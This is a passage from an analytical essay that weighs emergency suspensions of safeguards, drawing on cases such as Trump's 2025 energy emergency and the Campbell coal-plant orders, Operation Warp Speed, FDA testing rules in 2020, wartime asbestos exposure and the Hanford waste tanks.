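Those figures weaken the case for the later terminals more than the case for Wilhelmshaven. In the spring of 2022 nobody knew how cold the winter would be or how far industry could cut its gas use, so one or two floating terminals were a reasonable precaution. By the time the terminal at Mukran, on the holiday island of Rügen, began regular operation in 2024, Germany had gone through two winters without a gas shortage. The approvals will outlast the crisis, because the Act allows the terminals to import fossil gas until the end of 2043. In December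 2022 the EU also adopted a temporary regulation to speed up permits for renewable energy.

### The American energy emergency of 2025

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, though no supplier had cut the country off. He cited high prices, inadequate supply and infrastructure, hostile foreign powers that used energy as a weapon, and the electricity that new technology would need. He told agencies to use any lawful emergency powers they had to speed up energy projects. According to Kranz's *One year of Trump’s “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court* (2026), a Harvard Law School analysis, the declaration covers fossil fuels, uranium, hydropower, geothermal energy, biofuels and critical minerals, but not wind, solar or electricity storage.

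In April 2025 the Interior Department set up an optional fast track for energy companies. An environmental assessment, which determines whether a project is likely to do significant harm, would take about 14 days instead of the year the law ordinarily allows. An environmental impact statement, the fuller study for projects likely to do significant harm, would take about 28 days instead of up to two years.

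The Bureau of Land Management used the fast track for Velvet-Wood, a disused uranium and vanadium mine in Utah. It approved the mine on 23 May, 11 days after announcing the quick review. It published no draft, asked for no public comment and gave local tribes one week to respond. The tribes raised concerns about water contamination, cultural sites, the transport of uranium and the emergency procedure itself. The bureau listed these concerns in its assessment but did not explain whether or how it had addressed them.

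Velvet-Wood last produced ore in 1984. In August 2026, 15 months after the approval, its owner, Anfield Energy, set off the first underground blast there in about four decades (Lacostales, 2026, *Anfield Energy Conducts First Velvet-Wood Underground Blast in Roughly Four Decades*). This was still development work. Anfield planned to test its water-treatment plant for 60 days, then expected to spend two to three months pumping out the flooded workings. The ore would also need a mill, and the company was still trying to raise at least $50 million to reopen one (Tomesco, 2026, *SW US*). Other companies would then have to enrich the uranium and make it into fuel.

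R for this mine is therefore probably two years or more, and the quick review saved at most about 50 weeks. The mine could not help if the country needed the uranium within months, and there was time for a full review if the need was several years away. Getting the ore up to a year sooner is a gain, but firm plans to reopen the mine emerged only in 2025, a decade after it changed hands, so a full review would not have been the longest delay.

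Two other fast-tracked projects raise the same doubt to different degrees. In September 2025 the Interior Department's mining office completed an impact statement in 28 days for an expansion of the Black Butte coal mine in Wyoming. The expansion opens up more than 9 million tons of federal coal, and the department expects the mine to produce until 2039. Kranz estimates that the new coal will take many months, if not years, to add to the energy supply. Expanding Wildcat, a site in Utah where workers move waxy crude oil from trucks to trains, could have an effect sooner. The Bureau of Land Management published its assessment and, the same day, approved an expansion from 20,000 to 100,000 barrels a day. It described its consultation with tribes as ongoing, although it had already made the decision.

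### Seven orders for one power plant

A power plant that is already running only has to keep running, so R is close to zero. By that measure, the administration's orders to keep old coal plants open look much better than its mining approvals.

Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, planned to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant on 31 May 2025. Eight days before that, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay open for 90 days. It used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which allows it to compel power generation in a war or an emergency. It has since renewed the order six times, most recently until 12 February 2027. Kranz's history of the power makes it possible to compare these orders with earlier ones:

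| Orders | Who asked | Duration | What was to end them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potomac River, near Washington, DC, 2005–2007 | The city's utility regulator | About 18 months | Two new transmission lines |
| Yorktown, Virginia, 2017–2019 | The grid operator | Seven periods of 90 days | A transmission upgrade |
| Eight weather orders, 2020–2024 | Plant owners, grid operators or transmission companies | One to four days each | The end of the heat, cold or storm |
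| Campbell, Michigan, 2025–2027 | No outside body formally asked | Seven periods of 90 days | No stated condition |

The eight weather orders together covered at most 32 days, about a third of one Campbell order. But Yorktown ran on as many 90-day orders as Campbell, so length is not what sets the Campbell orders apart. The grid operator at Yorktown needed two coal units until it finished upgrading its transmission lines, and then told the department it no longer needed the order. At Potomac River, the department refused a request to run the plant around the clock and ordered extra power only when one of two vulnerable transmission lines was out of service. In both cases, the emergency order covered the time it took to carry out the ordinary remedy.

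At Campbell, regulators had already approved the ordinary remedy, which was to replace the plant. Consumers Energy had announced the closure in 2021. According to the D.C. Circuit's 2026 ruling in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*, Michigan's regulator and the regional grid operator both approved the replacement plan, finding that the new sources would meet reliability standards, more than make up for the lost power, cost less, and pollute less.

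The department disagrees that the region is safe without Campbell. Its first order cited a likely shortfall in the summer of 2025, and in August the department wrote that the emergency would probably last into later years, partly because of "prolific growth of data centers for the development of AI". In the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said such plants had "prevented blackouts and likely saved lives". The department also cited a federal winter assessment, based partly on the severe cold of early 2026, on the need for plants that can run on demand.

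This argument has some merit. Demand can outgrow a plan that a utility made in 2021, and a plant is hard to reopen once its workers have left, so keeping it open for another season has option value. The first 90-day order cost a net $53 million. If a blackout would do $10 billion of damage, the order has to remove only about a 1-in-190 chance of one to pass the basic test. The required reduction is larger than that, though, because the cost should also include the pollution.

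Data centres are a weaker argument for an emergency than they seem, because if demand is going to rise for years, state regulators and utilities have years to plan for it. The department could reply that new plants take too long to build. In that case, the right model would be Yorktown, with orders that last until a particular replacement is ready. Kranz finds it unclear what would lead the department to decide that the Campbell emergency was over.

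By November 2026, Consumers Energy's spending to keep Campbell open had grown to more than $300 million (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). The Sierra Club, an environmental group fighting the orders, puts the total for fossil fuel plants in six states at more than $600 million. Critics say Campbell costs more than $600,000 a day, close to the average of $590,000 a day under the first order. Federal regulators have rejected arguments that customers should not have to pay.

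It is less clear what customers got for the money. Environmental groups told the Associated Press that there was no evidence Campbell had ever been needed to avoid a grid emergency. Howland (2026) reports in *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?* that two of the six plants the department ordered to stay open in 2025 produced no electricity in the first quarter of 2026. By June another was offline for repairs. An idle plant can still be useful as a reserve if it would start when the grid needed it.

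Critics also argue that the administration held back energy it could have had. On the day he declared the emergency, Trump halted federal grants for energy projects across the country. His administration also paused approvals for wind projects, and in December 2025 it ordered work to stop on five large wind farms off the East Coast, some of which were already delivering power. *Judge orders Pentagon to restart stalled wind project reviews* (Tamborrino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in Oregon temporarily ordered the Defense Department to complete its reviews of stalled onshore wind farms. The government itself had lengthened the time these reviews took.

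The administration describes wind and solar power as intermittent, and it cited national security when it stopped the offshore projects. Intermittency is a fair concern on a still winter night, but it does not explain why the declaration leaves out storage, which is largely meant to solve that problem. As Kranz argues, an administration that expected to run out of electricity within months would want power from every source it could get.

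### The energy emergency in court

On 11 September 2026 the three judges of the D.C. Circuit panel ruled for Michigan, two other states and a group of environmental organisations. They held that section 202(c) applies only when the department identifies a risk of substantial harm from a power shortage that calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states. Long-term planning belongs to the states, and until 2025 the federal government had used the power for short crises, such as blackouts caused by war or extreme weather. On the judges' reading, the law already requires the department to show that time is short, and it had not done so.

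The department and a group of states led by West Virginia asked the full court to rehear the case. The states argued that the ruling came "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. On 13 November, while that request was pending, the department issued its seventh order for Campbell. Daly (2026), in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, writes that the case could end up at the Supreme Court.

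Fifteen states are separately challenging the quick environmental reviews in a federal court in Washington State. In March 2026 the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case, calling the harms speculative and arguing that the states could challenge individual permits instead. The states replied that this would be "judicial whack-a-mole" (Farah 2026, *Blue states urge court not to end lawsuit against Trump energy emergency*). At a hearing in October the judge wondered how courts should handle "a single executive directive that sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions" (Law360, *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*). The court was still considering whether the case could go ahead.

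Courts are slow to review emergency measures. The states sued on 9 May 2025, two weeks before the Bureau of Land Management approved Velvet-Wood, but Anfield was already blasting by the October hearing. The Campbell ruling came nearly 16 months after the first order, and the department had issued five more in the meantime.

### The Strait of Hormuz

A real shortage began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Carbon Brief's *EU strategy sets out 44 actions to limit 'fossil-fuel price shocks'* (2026) reports that the war paralysed shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf, and that attacks by both sides halted production at some of the world's largest oil and gas facilities. Oil cost more than $100 a barrel for much of March. By late April, after a ceasefire, the price had fallen below $100 but was still high, and the EU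 had spent an extra €24 billion on imported fuel.

The harm had already arrived, so R had to be very small. Carbon Brief counted more than 200 measures in 60 countries in the first month. Governments cut fuel taxes, banned some driving and rationed fuel, all of which can take effect within days and need no environmental review. Some governments also sped up renewable energy construction, which would help mainly in later crises.

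The European Commission's plan, published in April, gives some idea of which safeguards were relaxed. The Commission said it would relax its state-aid rules, which limit government subsidies to companies, so that countries could support the worst-hit industries for a limited time. It also suggested that countries could delay closing nuclear plants, but left that choice to them. It kept the EU's emissions trading system, which makes power plants and factories pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, and continued an update it had begun before the war. About half of the plan's 44 actions would expand clean energy or electrification.

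Trump had cited foreign threats to energy supplies 13 months before the war, so his supporters could argue that Hormuz proved him right about the danger. But Hormuz did not show that the fast track was a useful response. Velvet-Wood had produced no ore, and a coal plant in Michigan can do very little to replace oil. Wildcat is the only one of the three fast-tracked projects that handles oil, and at full capacity its expansion would move an extra 80,000 barrels a day, about 0.4 percent of the roughly 20 million that used to pass through the strait.

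## Whether the safeguard is the obstacle

The Velvet-Wood mine would have been slow to deliver uranium even without a full environmental review. The claim that the safeguard is the obstacle fails when something else would have taken just as long.

### The limiting step

The speed of an emergency response depends mostly on its slowest step, which is often getting enough materials, staff or money. Speeding up any other step hardly helps. For example, President Trump's 2020 order to keep meat plants open could not supply the healthy workers needed to run them.

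The three clocks added the safeguard's time, S, to the time the work takes, as if everybody sat idle during a review. Usually people can order materials, hire staff and raise money in the meantime. Call the time for those preparations M. Work can start after whichever takes longer, so suspending the safeguard saves

max(S, M) − M

If a safeguard takes longer than the other preparations, skipping it saves only the difference. Otherwise, skipping it saves no time. In the flood town, the survey takes 21 days. If the bulldozers need 19 days to arrive, skipping the survey saves two days, although the mayor will probably tell the council that it saves three weeks.

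The mayor can also speed up the survey by hiring a second drilling crew, or have trucks bring earth to the riverbank while the first crew drills. If the drillers find sand, the town has wasted some money on trucking, but nobody ends up living behind a bad levee, as they might if she skipped the survey.

### Operation Warp Speed

A new vaccine typically takes a decade or more to develop. On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments that aimed to produce 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, the first by January 2021. It supported six vaccines that used three technologies, so that a flaw in one technology would not affect them all. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion.

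| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| 16 March | Moderna injects its first volunteer |
| 15 May | The government announces Warp Speed |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer begin their large trials |
| 6 October | The FDA publishes its safety standard for emergency authorisation |
| 9 November | Pfizer reports its first result on effectiveness |
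| 11 December | The FDA authorises Pfizer's vaccine |
| 14 December | The first Americans outside the trials receive it |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises Moderna's vaccine |

Companies normally test a vaccine on people in three phases. Phase 1 looks for harmful effects in fewer than 100 volunteers, phase 2 involves up to several hundred, and phase 3 involves thousands and tests whether the vaccine prevents disease. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before completing phase 1. One company spent three weeks reviewing its phase 2 data before moving on, instead of the usual six months. At least half of the companies began human trials before finishing some of their animal studies.

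The biggest financial gamble was starting large-scale production while the trials were still running. In some cases the government agreed to bear the companies' losses if a vaccine failed. The government would then have had to throw away millions of doses, but nobody would have received them.

One company skipped the search for the lowest dose that would work and accepted that it might be using more vaccine per person than necessary. But all six companies gave their vaccine to a small group first and checked for side effects and an immune response before starting a large trial.

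They also kept the large trials. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 volunteers, and Pfizer and its partner BioNTech enrolled about 44,000. Half received a placebo, and researchers counted who fell ill as the volunteers went about their ordinary lives. In Pfizer's trial, 170 people fell ill, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases (1 − 8/162).

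The slowest part of a large vaccine trial is waiting for enough volunteers to catch the disease. With a tenth as many volunteers, Pfizer would have needed about ten times as long to count 170 cases. A large trial is therefore the fast way to learn whether a vaccine prevents disease, which the earlier phases could not have shown. The German company CureVac used the same messenger-RNA technology as Pfizer and Moderna, but its vaccine was only about 48 percent effective in its large trial in 2021. Newer variants of the virus probably explain part of the gap between its result and theirs.

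### Two months of follow-up

The US drug regulator, the FDA, wanted vaccine companies to follow trial volunteers for a median of two months after the last dose before asking for emergency authorisation. For full approval it typically expects at least six months. Most harmful effects of vaccines appear within six weeks, as the nerve disorder linked to the 1976 swine flu vaccine generally did, so two months of follow-up would catch most of them.

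The large trials had started in late July and people needed two injections several weeks apart, so this standard ruled out an authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November. The White House blocked the guidance's formal release. On 6 October the FDA posted the standard online in briefing papers for a meeting of its vaccine advisers, as WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House* reports. The White House cleared the guidance shortly afterwards. Trump called it "just another political hit job", according to AFP's *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine* (2020).

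The standard caused little delay. Pfizer reported its first effectiveness result on 9 November and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had the follow-up data. It had also dropped a plan to check its results after only 32 cases, so looser rules overall might have saved somewhat more than those eleven days. Covid was killing more than a thousand Americans a day by then, so even a short delay probably led to some deaths. But the FDA also needed people to accept the vaccine, and Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) reports that the agency intended the guidelines to build public confidence.

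After authorisation, production problems limited the supply of vaccine, and dropping the trials would not have fixed them. By 31 January 2021 Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had agreed to deliver by the end of March. There were too few factories that could fill vials. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had previously been ready to ship within a week. The government used the Defense Production Act to prioritise 18 supply contracts, sped up visas for foreign technicians, and arranged for 16 quality-control staff from the Defense Department to work at two plants.

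A few million doses given to nursing-home residents in September could still have saved many lives, and some people argued at the time for authorising a vaccine on early data. But in September nobody knew which of the six vaccines worked.

### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

Estimates of the benefit differ by a factor of about eight:

| Study | Deaths averted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, based on excess deaths | 19.8 million | December 2020 to December 2021 |
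| Watson and colleagues, based on reported deaths | 14.4 million | December 2020 to December 2021 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | 2.5 million | 2020 to October 2024 |

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many deaths vaccination prevented in 185 countries and territories. It models the spread of the virus with the vaccinations that took place and with none, then compares the death tolls. The lower of its two estimates relies on official Covid death counts. Many countries miss a large share of Covid deaths, so the higher estimate uses excess deaths, the number above what a normal year would bring.

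The model assumes that people would have behaved the same way in 2021 without vaccines, even though many countries lifted restrictions that year because so many people had been vaccinated. Without vaccines, governments would probably have kept restrictions longer and people would have been more careful. Fewer people would then have died than the 31.4 million the model estimates, possibly far fewer, though schools would have stayed closed longer and more work would have been lost.

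The 2.5 million comes from a study led by the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis. HealthDay's *COVID Vaccines Saved More Than 2.5 Million Lives, Mostly Seniors* (2025) reports that this is one death averted for every 5,400 doses. Watson and colleagues' estimate of 19.8 million implies one for every 280. Most of the gap must come from the studies' different estimates of how many people would have caught the virus and died without a vaccine. Some low estimates leave out people whom vaccines protected indirectly by slowing the spread of the virus, but that can't explain most of the difference, because Watson and colleagues attribute 15.5 million of their 19.8 million to the direct protection of vaccinated people.

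*Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) discusses another low estimate, 4.1 million deaths averted, from a study by Sevilla and colleagues. It attributes the difference largely to that study's use of officially reported cases, which run far below the true number in countries with weak records, and partly to a different statistical method. The 2026 paper builds on the model of Watson and colleagues, two of whom are also among its authors, so it is not an independent check on the high figures. It estimates that developing and delivering the vaccines cost $79.4 billion, which is about $19,000 per death averted if the vaccines averted 4.1 million deaths.

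The obstacle premise depends on the gain from having the vaccines sooner. The first-year figures come close to measuring that gain, because they compare a vaccine in December 2020 with no vaccine until at least December 2021. But they cover the whole world, and companies outside Warp Speed made many of the doses. Warp Speed's share of the gain is smaller, and almost all of it came from overlapping steps and paying for factories early.

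### Two approvals without a large trial

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug that Trump had promoted, for some hospital patients with Covid-19. The evidence was a few small studies without proper comparison groups. The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards* describes the October vaccine guidance as far more rigorous than the standard the FDA had used for hydroxychloroquine.

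It was partly true that the safeguard was the obstacle. Factories already made hydroxychloroquine, and companies had donated millions of doses to the national stockpile, so hospitals needed only the authorisation to use those doses. Doctors could already prescribe the drug from ordinary supplies. But removing an obstacle helps only if the treatment works. Recovery, a British trial that assigned hospital patients to treatments at random, began testing hydroxychloroquine in late March, and results announced on 5 June showed that it did not work. Within 28 days, 27 percent of patients who received the drug had died, compared with 25 percent of those who did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June.

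The Recovery trial took about ten weeks to test hydroxychloroquine properly. It gave patients the drug too, but was designed to measure whether the drug worked. Eleven days after finding no benefit from hydroxychloroquine, the trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after trials on 76 people. The large trial began in September. Unlike hydroxychloroquine, Sputnik V seems to have worked, and interim results published in February 2021 put its effectiveness at 91.6 percent.

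But the early approval saved Russia very little time, because the large trial had not been the limiting step. In late October President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russia lacked some of the equipment for mass production. Moscow opened its vaccination clinics to high-risk workers on 5 December, three days before Britain gave its first doses of a vaccine that had been through a full trial. Polls in early 2021 found that most Russians did not want the vaccine. The rushed approval may have contributed, though many Russians also distrusted vaccines, and the government, for other reasons.

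### The missing tests of February 2020

Sometimes a safeguard really is the obstacle. In January 2020 a team led by Keith Jerome and Alex Greninger at the University of Washington's virology laboratory in Seattle began developing a test for the new virus. They had a working version in about two weeks, and the law did not require special federal clearance to use it, according to *What Went Wrong* (2023).

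Hospital laboratories often design tests for their own patients, and for decades the FDA had generally chosen not to enforce its rules against them. On 4 February the health secretary, Alex Azar, made the declaration that activates emergency use authorisations. These lower the standard of evidence for manufacturers, which have to show only that a product may be effective instead of giving reasonable assurance that it is. But from that day the FDA expected every laboratory to get an authorisation before using its own coronavirus test, so laboratories that had needed no permission before the emergency now needed it. The FDA had a reason, since a wrong result in an epidemic can harm people well beyond the patient.

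On the same day, the FDA authorised a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. It was the only authorised test in the country for the next three and a half weeks. The CDC sent it to 115 laboratories, most of them run by states and cities. By 10 February, ten laboratories had reported that one component, called N3, did not work, and by 12 February, 26 had. An FDA official later traced the fault to contamination during manufacturing.

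The N3 part of the test was there to catch related viruses, and laboratories could detect the new one without it. But they had to use the test exactly as the FDA had authorised it, so they could not leave N3 out. The FDA allowed them to do so on 26 February, after the CDC had supplied data to show that this was safe. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the health department's Office of Inspector General, found that the FDA had assumed that dozens of public laboratories were testing until it learned on 21 February that there were seven.

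Officials had grown used to relying on the CDC. Scott Becker, who heads the association of public health laboratories, is quoted in The Columbian's *Single point of failure* as saying that in earlier outbreaks "we've never had the test fail right out of the gate".

On 29 February the FDA changed its policy to let qualified laboratories check their own test, notify the agency, start testing, and apply for authorisation within 15 working days. Seven did so within a week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May.

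The rule was one of several obstacles. Private developers needed samples of the virus to prove that their tests worked, and the FDA points out that they could not buy any until late February. Of 226 developers who told the inspector general that they had tried to get samples, 77 percent had found it at least somewhat difficult. Many laboratories also didn't know that they could apply. Even so, the rule was the main obstacle for the laboratory in Seattle, and probably for the others that were ready within a week of its removal. After that, shortages of swabs and chemicals became the main obstacle for many laboratories. Military planes flew swabs in from northern Italy. By the end of March the country was running almost 100,000 tests a day, according to RAPS's *FDA Points to Slow Deployment of Commercial Tests* (2020).

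Nobody can say precisely how much harm the delay caused. On 25 February, researchers in Seattle tested some nasal swabs they had collected for a flu study, without approval to do so. They found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled abroad, which meant it was already spreading locally. Officials had missed weeks in which outbreaks were still small enough to trace. More tests would have helped only if officials had acted on the results, so it would be wrong to blame the rule for all the deaths that followed.

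Lifting the rule also had drawbacks. Of the first seven laboratories, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three had problems with design or validation. The FDA later examined 125 applications for laboratories' own tests and found design or validation problems in 82. Some patients probably got wrong results in the weeks before the FDA caught the errors. But the new policy had only moved the FDA's review to after testing began, and each laboratory still had to check its test before using it.

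The FDA went further with antibody tests, which show whether someone has had the virus in the past. From 16 March companies could sell them without FDA review, as long as they had checked the tests themselves and notified the agency. By the end of April 164 commercial tests were on sale, some with false claims that they could diagnose Covid or had FDA approval. Officials began to require applications in May, and by November they had removed 167 antibody tests from the list of permitted tests. They later called the March policy "flawed". Antibody tests were mainly useful for research, so there had been much less reason to hurry.

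### Spruce for aircraft

Aircraft makers in the Second World War wanted Sitka spruce because it is very strong for its weight. They had used up most of the easily reached trees elsewhere, but Olympic National Park in Washington State had a lot of them. Britain and other allies began asking for the park's timber in 1940, and the pressure grew after the United States entered the war.

During the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson had already shrunk the national monument that preceded Olympic National Park, after being told that it held manganese for weapons. Little manganese turned up, but the land he removed included large trees that mill owners had wanted, according to Sowards's *Olympic National Park's Canonical History*. In 1918 the government also built a railway to bring out spruce for biplanes, but the war ended before the line was finished. The local mill never processed any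 spruce for aircraft, according to the National Park Service's *From Timber for World War I Airplanes to Providing Fish Habitat Today*.

Newton Drury, who ran the National Park Service during the Second World War, did not refuse logging outright because he did not want the service accused of sabotaging the war effort. He wanted the parks' forests to stay closed unless someone showed that the war required the trees and that the wood was unavailable elsewhere. His staff looked for other stands of spruce and fir, including in British Columbia. In 1943 the service agreed to let loggers cut 3 million board feet (a board foot is a plank a foot square and an inch thick) in the Queets Corridor, which the government owned but had not yet added to the park.

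That July, Congress held hearings on opening the park itself to logging. Local chambers of commerce passed resolutions asking for logging of every species, not just the spruce that aircraft makers wanted most.

The War Production Board, which allocated the country's materials, eventually concluded that aircraft production did not need the park's spruce, so the park's rules had not been limiting production. More aluminium had become available, and manufacturers were no longer building the C-76 cargo plane out of wood. In June 1944 a trade magazine, *The Timberman*, quoted the board as saying that no more spruce would go to Britain.

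## Whether the damage can be repaired later

Many of the trees that loggers wanted in Olympic National Park were hundreds of years old. The Park Service could have replanted after the war, but nobody alive then would have seen the forest recover. This counts against the premise that the damage could be repaired later.

The value of a promise to repair damage later depends on how long the damage stays hidden, whether anyone can undo it, and who bears it. If the flood town's levee stands on sand, a crew can dig out the bad stretch in August if someone looks for it. Otherwise the town finds out when the levee fails, and though it can then rebuild the houses, it can't bring back anyone who drowned.

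### Asbestos in the shipyards

American shipyards employed 168,000 people in June 1940 and 1.7 million in December 1943, according to the podcast *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*. Most warships ran on steam, and workers wrapped the pipes and boilers in asbestos, a mineral fibre that resists heat. Sawing and mixing it filled the air with dust. People who breathe the dust for years can develop asbestosis, lung scarring that no treatment can reverse.

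The Navy knew before the war that asbestos was dangerous. A Navy medical bulletin had listed asbestos work as hazardous in 1922, and by 1938 men in the asbestos mixing room at the Brooklyn Navy Yard were wearing masks. In March 1941 Commander C. S. Stephenson, the Navy's chief officer for preventive medicine, wrote to the surgeon general about asbestos workers in the shipyards: "I am certain that we are not protecting the men as we should."

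Early in 1943, the U.S. Navy and Maritime Commission's *Minimum requirements for safety and industrial health in contract shipyards* (1943) set rules for private yards that built government ships. Its rules on asbestosis required yards to keep dusty work apart from other work, use ventilation or respirators, and give workers regular medical examinations. So nobody formally suspended the safeguard, but at least some yards did without it. One wartime dust count was 142 million particles per cubic foot, about 28 times the limit that the Public Health Service had recommended in 1938.

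Fleischer, Viles and colleagues X-rayed 1,074 pipe coverers for *A Health Survey of Pipe Covering Operations in Constructing Naval Vessels* (1946). They found three with asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But about 95 percent of the men had done it for less than ten years, and all three with the disease had done it for more than twenty, so most of the men surveyed had not yet had time to fall ill.

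Britain's chief inspector of factories, A. W. Garrett, was more careful. In August 1945 he warned shipbuilders that asbestos dust might have no apparent effects at first but serious ones later, according to *The Asbestos Hazard at Shipyards* by IBAS, a group that campaigns against asbestos.

*Asbestos Exposure During Naval Vessel Overhaul* (Marr, 1964) describes the insulation shop at Long Beach Naval Shipyard, which had 50 to 80 employees. Several men were on disability pay and one had died of asbestosis. Marr warned that X-rays could not control the hazard, because asbestosis usually takes at least seven years to develop. The industrial hygienist J. LeRoy Balzer found the disease in about a quarter of insulators with twenty or more years of exposure.

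Asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. It usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure, so someone who breathed the dust in 1943 could fall ill in 1985. Veterans make up about 30 percent of Americans diagnosed with it, according to the *Asbestos* podcast. That figure overstates the role of military service, since most patients are elderly men and many elderly men once served. It also includes people who served long after 1945, because the Navy kept using asbestos for decades. Nobody has a firm count of the deaths caused by wartime work alone.

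The Navy had a strong argument for using asbestos, because the country needed ships and they had to be insulated, but a much weaker one for exposing workers to the dust. Masks, exhaust fans and a separate room for sawing would have cost a yard some money and slowed work a little, so leaving them out did very little to help win the war. The workers bore nearly all the harm, and many didn't know about it. Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, believed that the dust "dissolves as it hits your lungs". He learned in January 1969 that it doesn't, and he died in June 1970. His lawsuit opened the way for thousands of others against asbestos manufacturers, but compensation for the families could not repair anyone's lungs.

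### Pollution enforcement in 2020

Asbestos stayed hidden because the diseases were slow. A government can also hide harm by suspending the measurements that would reveal it.

In March 2020 the head of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, asked President Trump to excuse its members from routine pollution monitoring and reporting. Six days later, on 26 March, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it did not expect to fine companies that did not carry out these duties because of Covid-19, as Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID* recounts. The policy applied from 13 March to 31 August.

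The EPA's pandemic policy responded to a real problem, since sick or absent staff and closed laboratories could make tests impossible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020), companies still had to obey their pollution limits and report accidental releases, and the EPA planned to check their excuses case by case after the pandemic. Bloomberg Government's *Relaxed EPA Enforcement Threatens Mission, Agency Watchdog Says* reports that Andrew Wheeler, who ran the agency, told senators that the policy allowed nobody to increase emissions.

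The EPA relies heavily on companies' own tests to learn whether they are obeying pollution limits. In March and April 2020, companies ran 40 percent fewer smokestack tests than a year earlier. More than 16,500 facilities failed to file water quality reports, although only 325 had told the agency they would be unable to. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Total National Reported Clean Air Act Compliance-Monitoring Activities Decreased Slightly* (2021) found only a small national drop in regulators' own monitoring of compliance with air pollution rules, with wide differences between states.

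In *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, Persico and Johnson (2020) tried to measure how air pollution changed after 26 March. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time in one group with the change in another and assumes that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. Their sample was the 2,106 American counties with at least one site that releases toxic air pollution and reports to an EPA inventory. They compared daily readings of fine particles before and after that date in the 650 counties with six or more of these sites and the 1,456 with fewer, adjusting for stay-at-home orders and for travel distances estimated from mobile phone data. In their analysis of Covid-19 cases and deaths, they also adjusted for the weather.

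After 26 March, fine-particle pollution in the counties with many sites was about 12 percent higher than expected from the trend in the other counties. The published version of *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Persico and Johnson, 2021) linked that increase to 53 percent more Covid-19 cases and 10.6 percent more deaths.

The rise in pollution is the more believable result. Persico found no such rise after the same date in 2017, 2018 or 2019, and the counties where pollution rose had more sites that the EPA had already marked as serious violators. A journal rejected an early version of the paper because sick workers, rather than the absence of fines, might have caused the extra pollution. Persico then left out every county that had Covid-19 cases before the policy began and still found the rise. But lockdowns emptied the roads almost everywhere while many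 factories kept running, so the air could have improved less in industrial counties even if enforcement hadn't changed.

The estimated health effects are hard to accept at their full size. The extra pollution was 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre. Austin et al. (2020) used daily changes in wind direction, which are unrelated to enforcement, and found that one extra microgram raised cases by roughly 2 percent. At that rate, the relaxed policy would have raised cases in the affected counties by less than 2 percent, not 53 percent. The counties with many sites also averaged more than seven times the population of the others, and the epidemic was taking off in populous places just as the policy began. Persico and Johnson adjusted for this in several ways, but their estimates changed a lot between versions. In the 2020 paper, each extra microgram nearly doubled the daily death rate.

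An EPA spokeswoman said there was "no support" in the research for blaming the policy for extra pollution. If companies had kept testing their smokestacks, the agency could have checked its own records to see whether the policy was to blame. Instead, people living near refineries and chemical plants may have breathed more pollution for five months, and they have no way to find out how much.

### The tanks at Hanford

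The people who ran the Hanford plutonium plant always knew about its waste, so Hanford is a better test of whether damage can be repaired once everyone knows about it.

Workers there dissolved uranium fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which left large volumes of radioactive liquid. Stainless steel tanks could have held the acid, but stainless steel was scarce during the war, so engineers neutralised the acid with lye and stored the waste underground in tanks lined with ordinary carbon steel. The lye increased the volume of waste and made some of it settle into a thick sludge. The engineers considered the tanks temporary and left the question of permanent disposal to their successors.

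Eighty years later, most of the waste is still in tanks. GAO's *Hanford Cleanup* (2026) counts about 55 million gallons in 177 tanks. Officials assume that 12 of the 43 single-walled tanks in three groups are leaking. In 2025, the Department of Energy began turning some of the less radioactive waste into glass and estimated that cleaning the whole site would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion, with active work until 2086. Since the estimate three years earlier, the lower figure had risen by $72 billion and the higher one had fallen by about $44 billion, and the government had already spent $65 billion, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or somewhat more than $30 billion in today's money.

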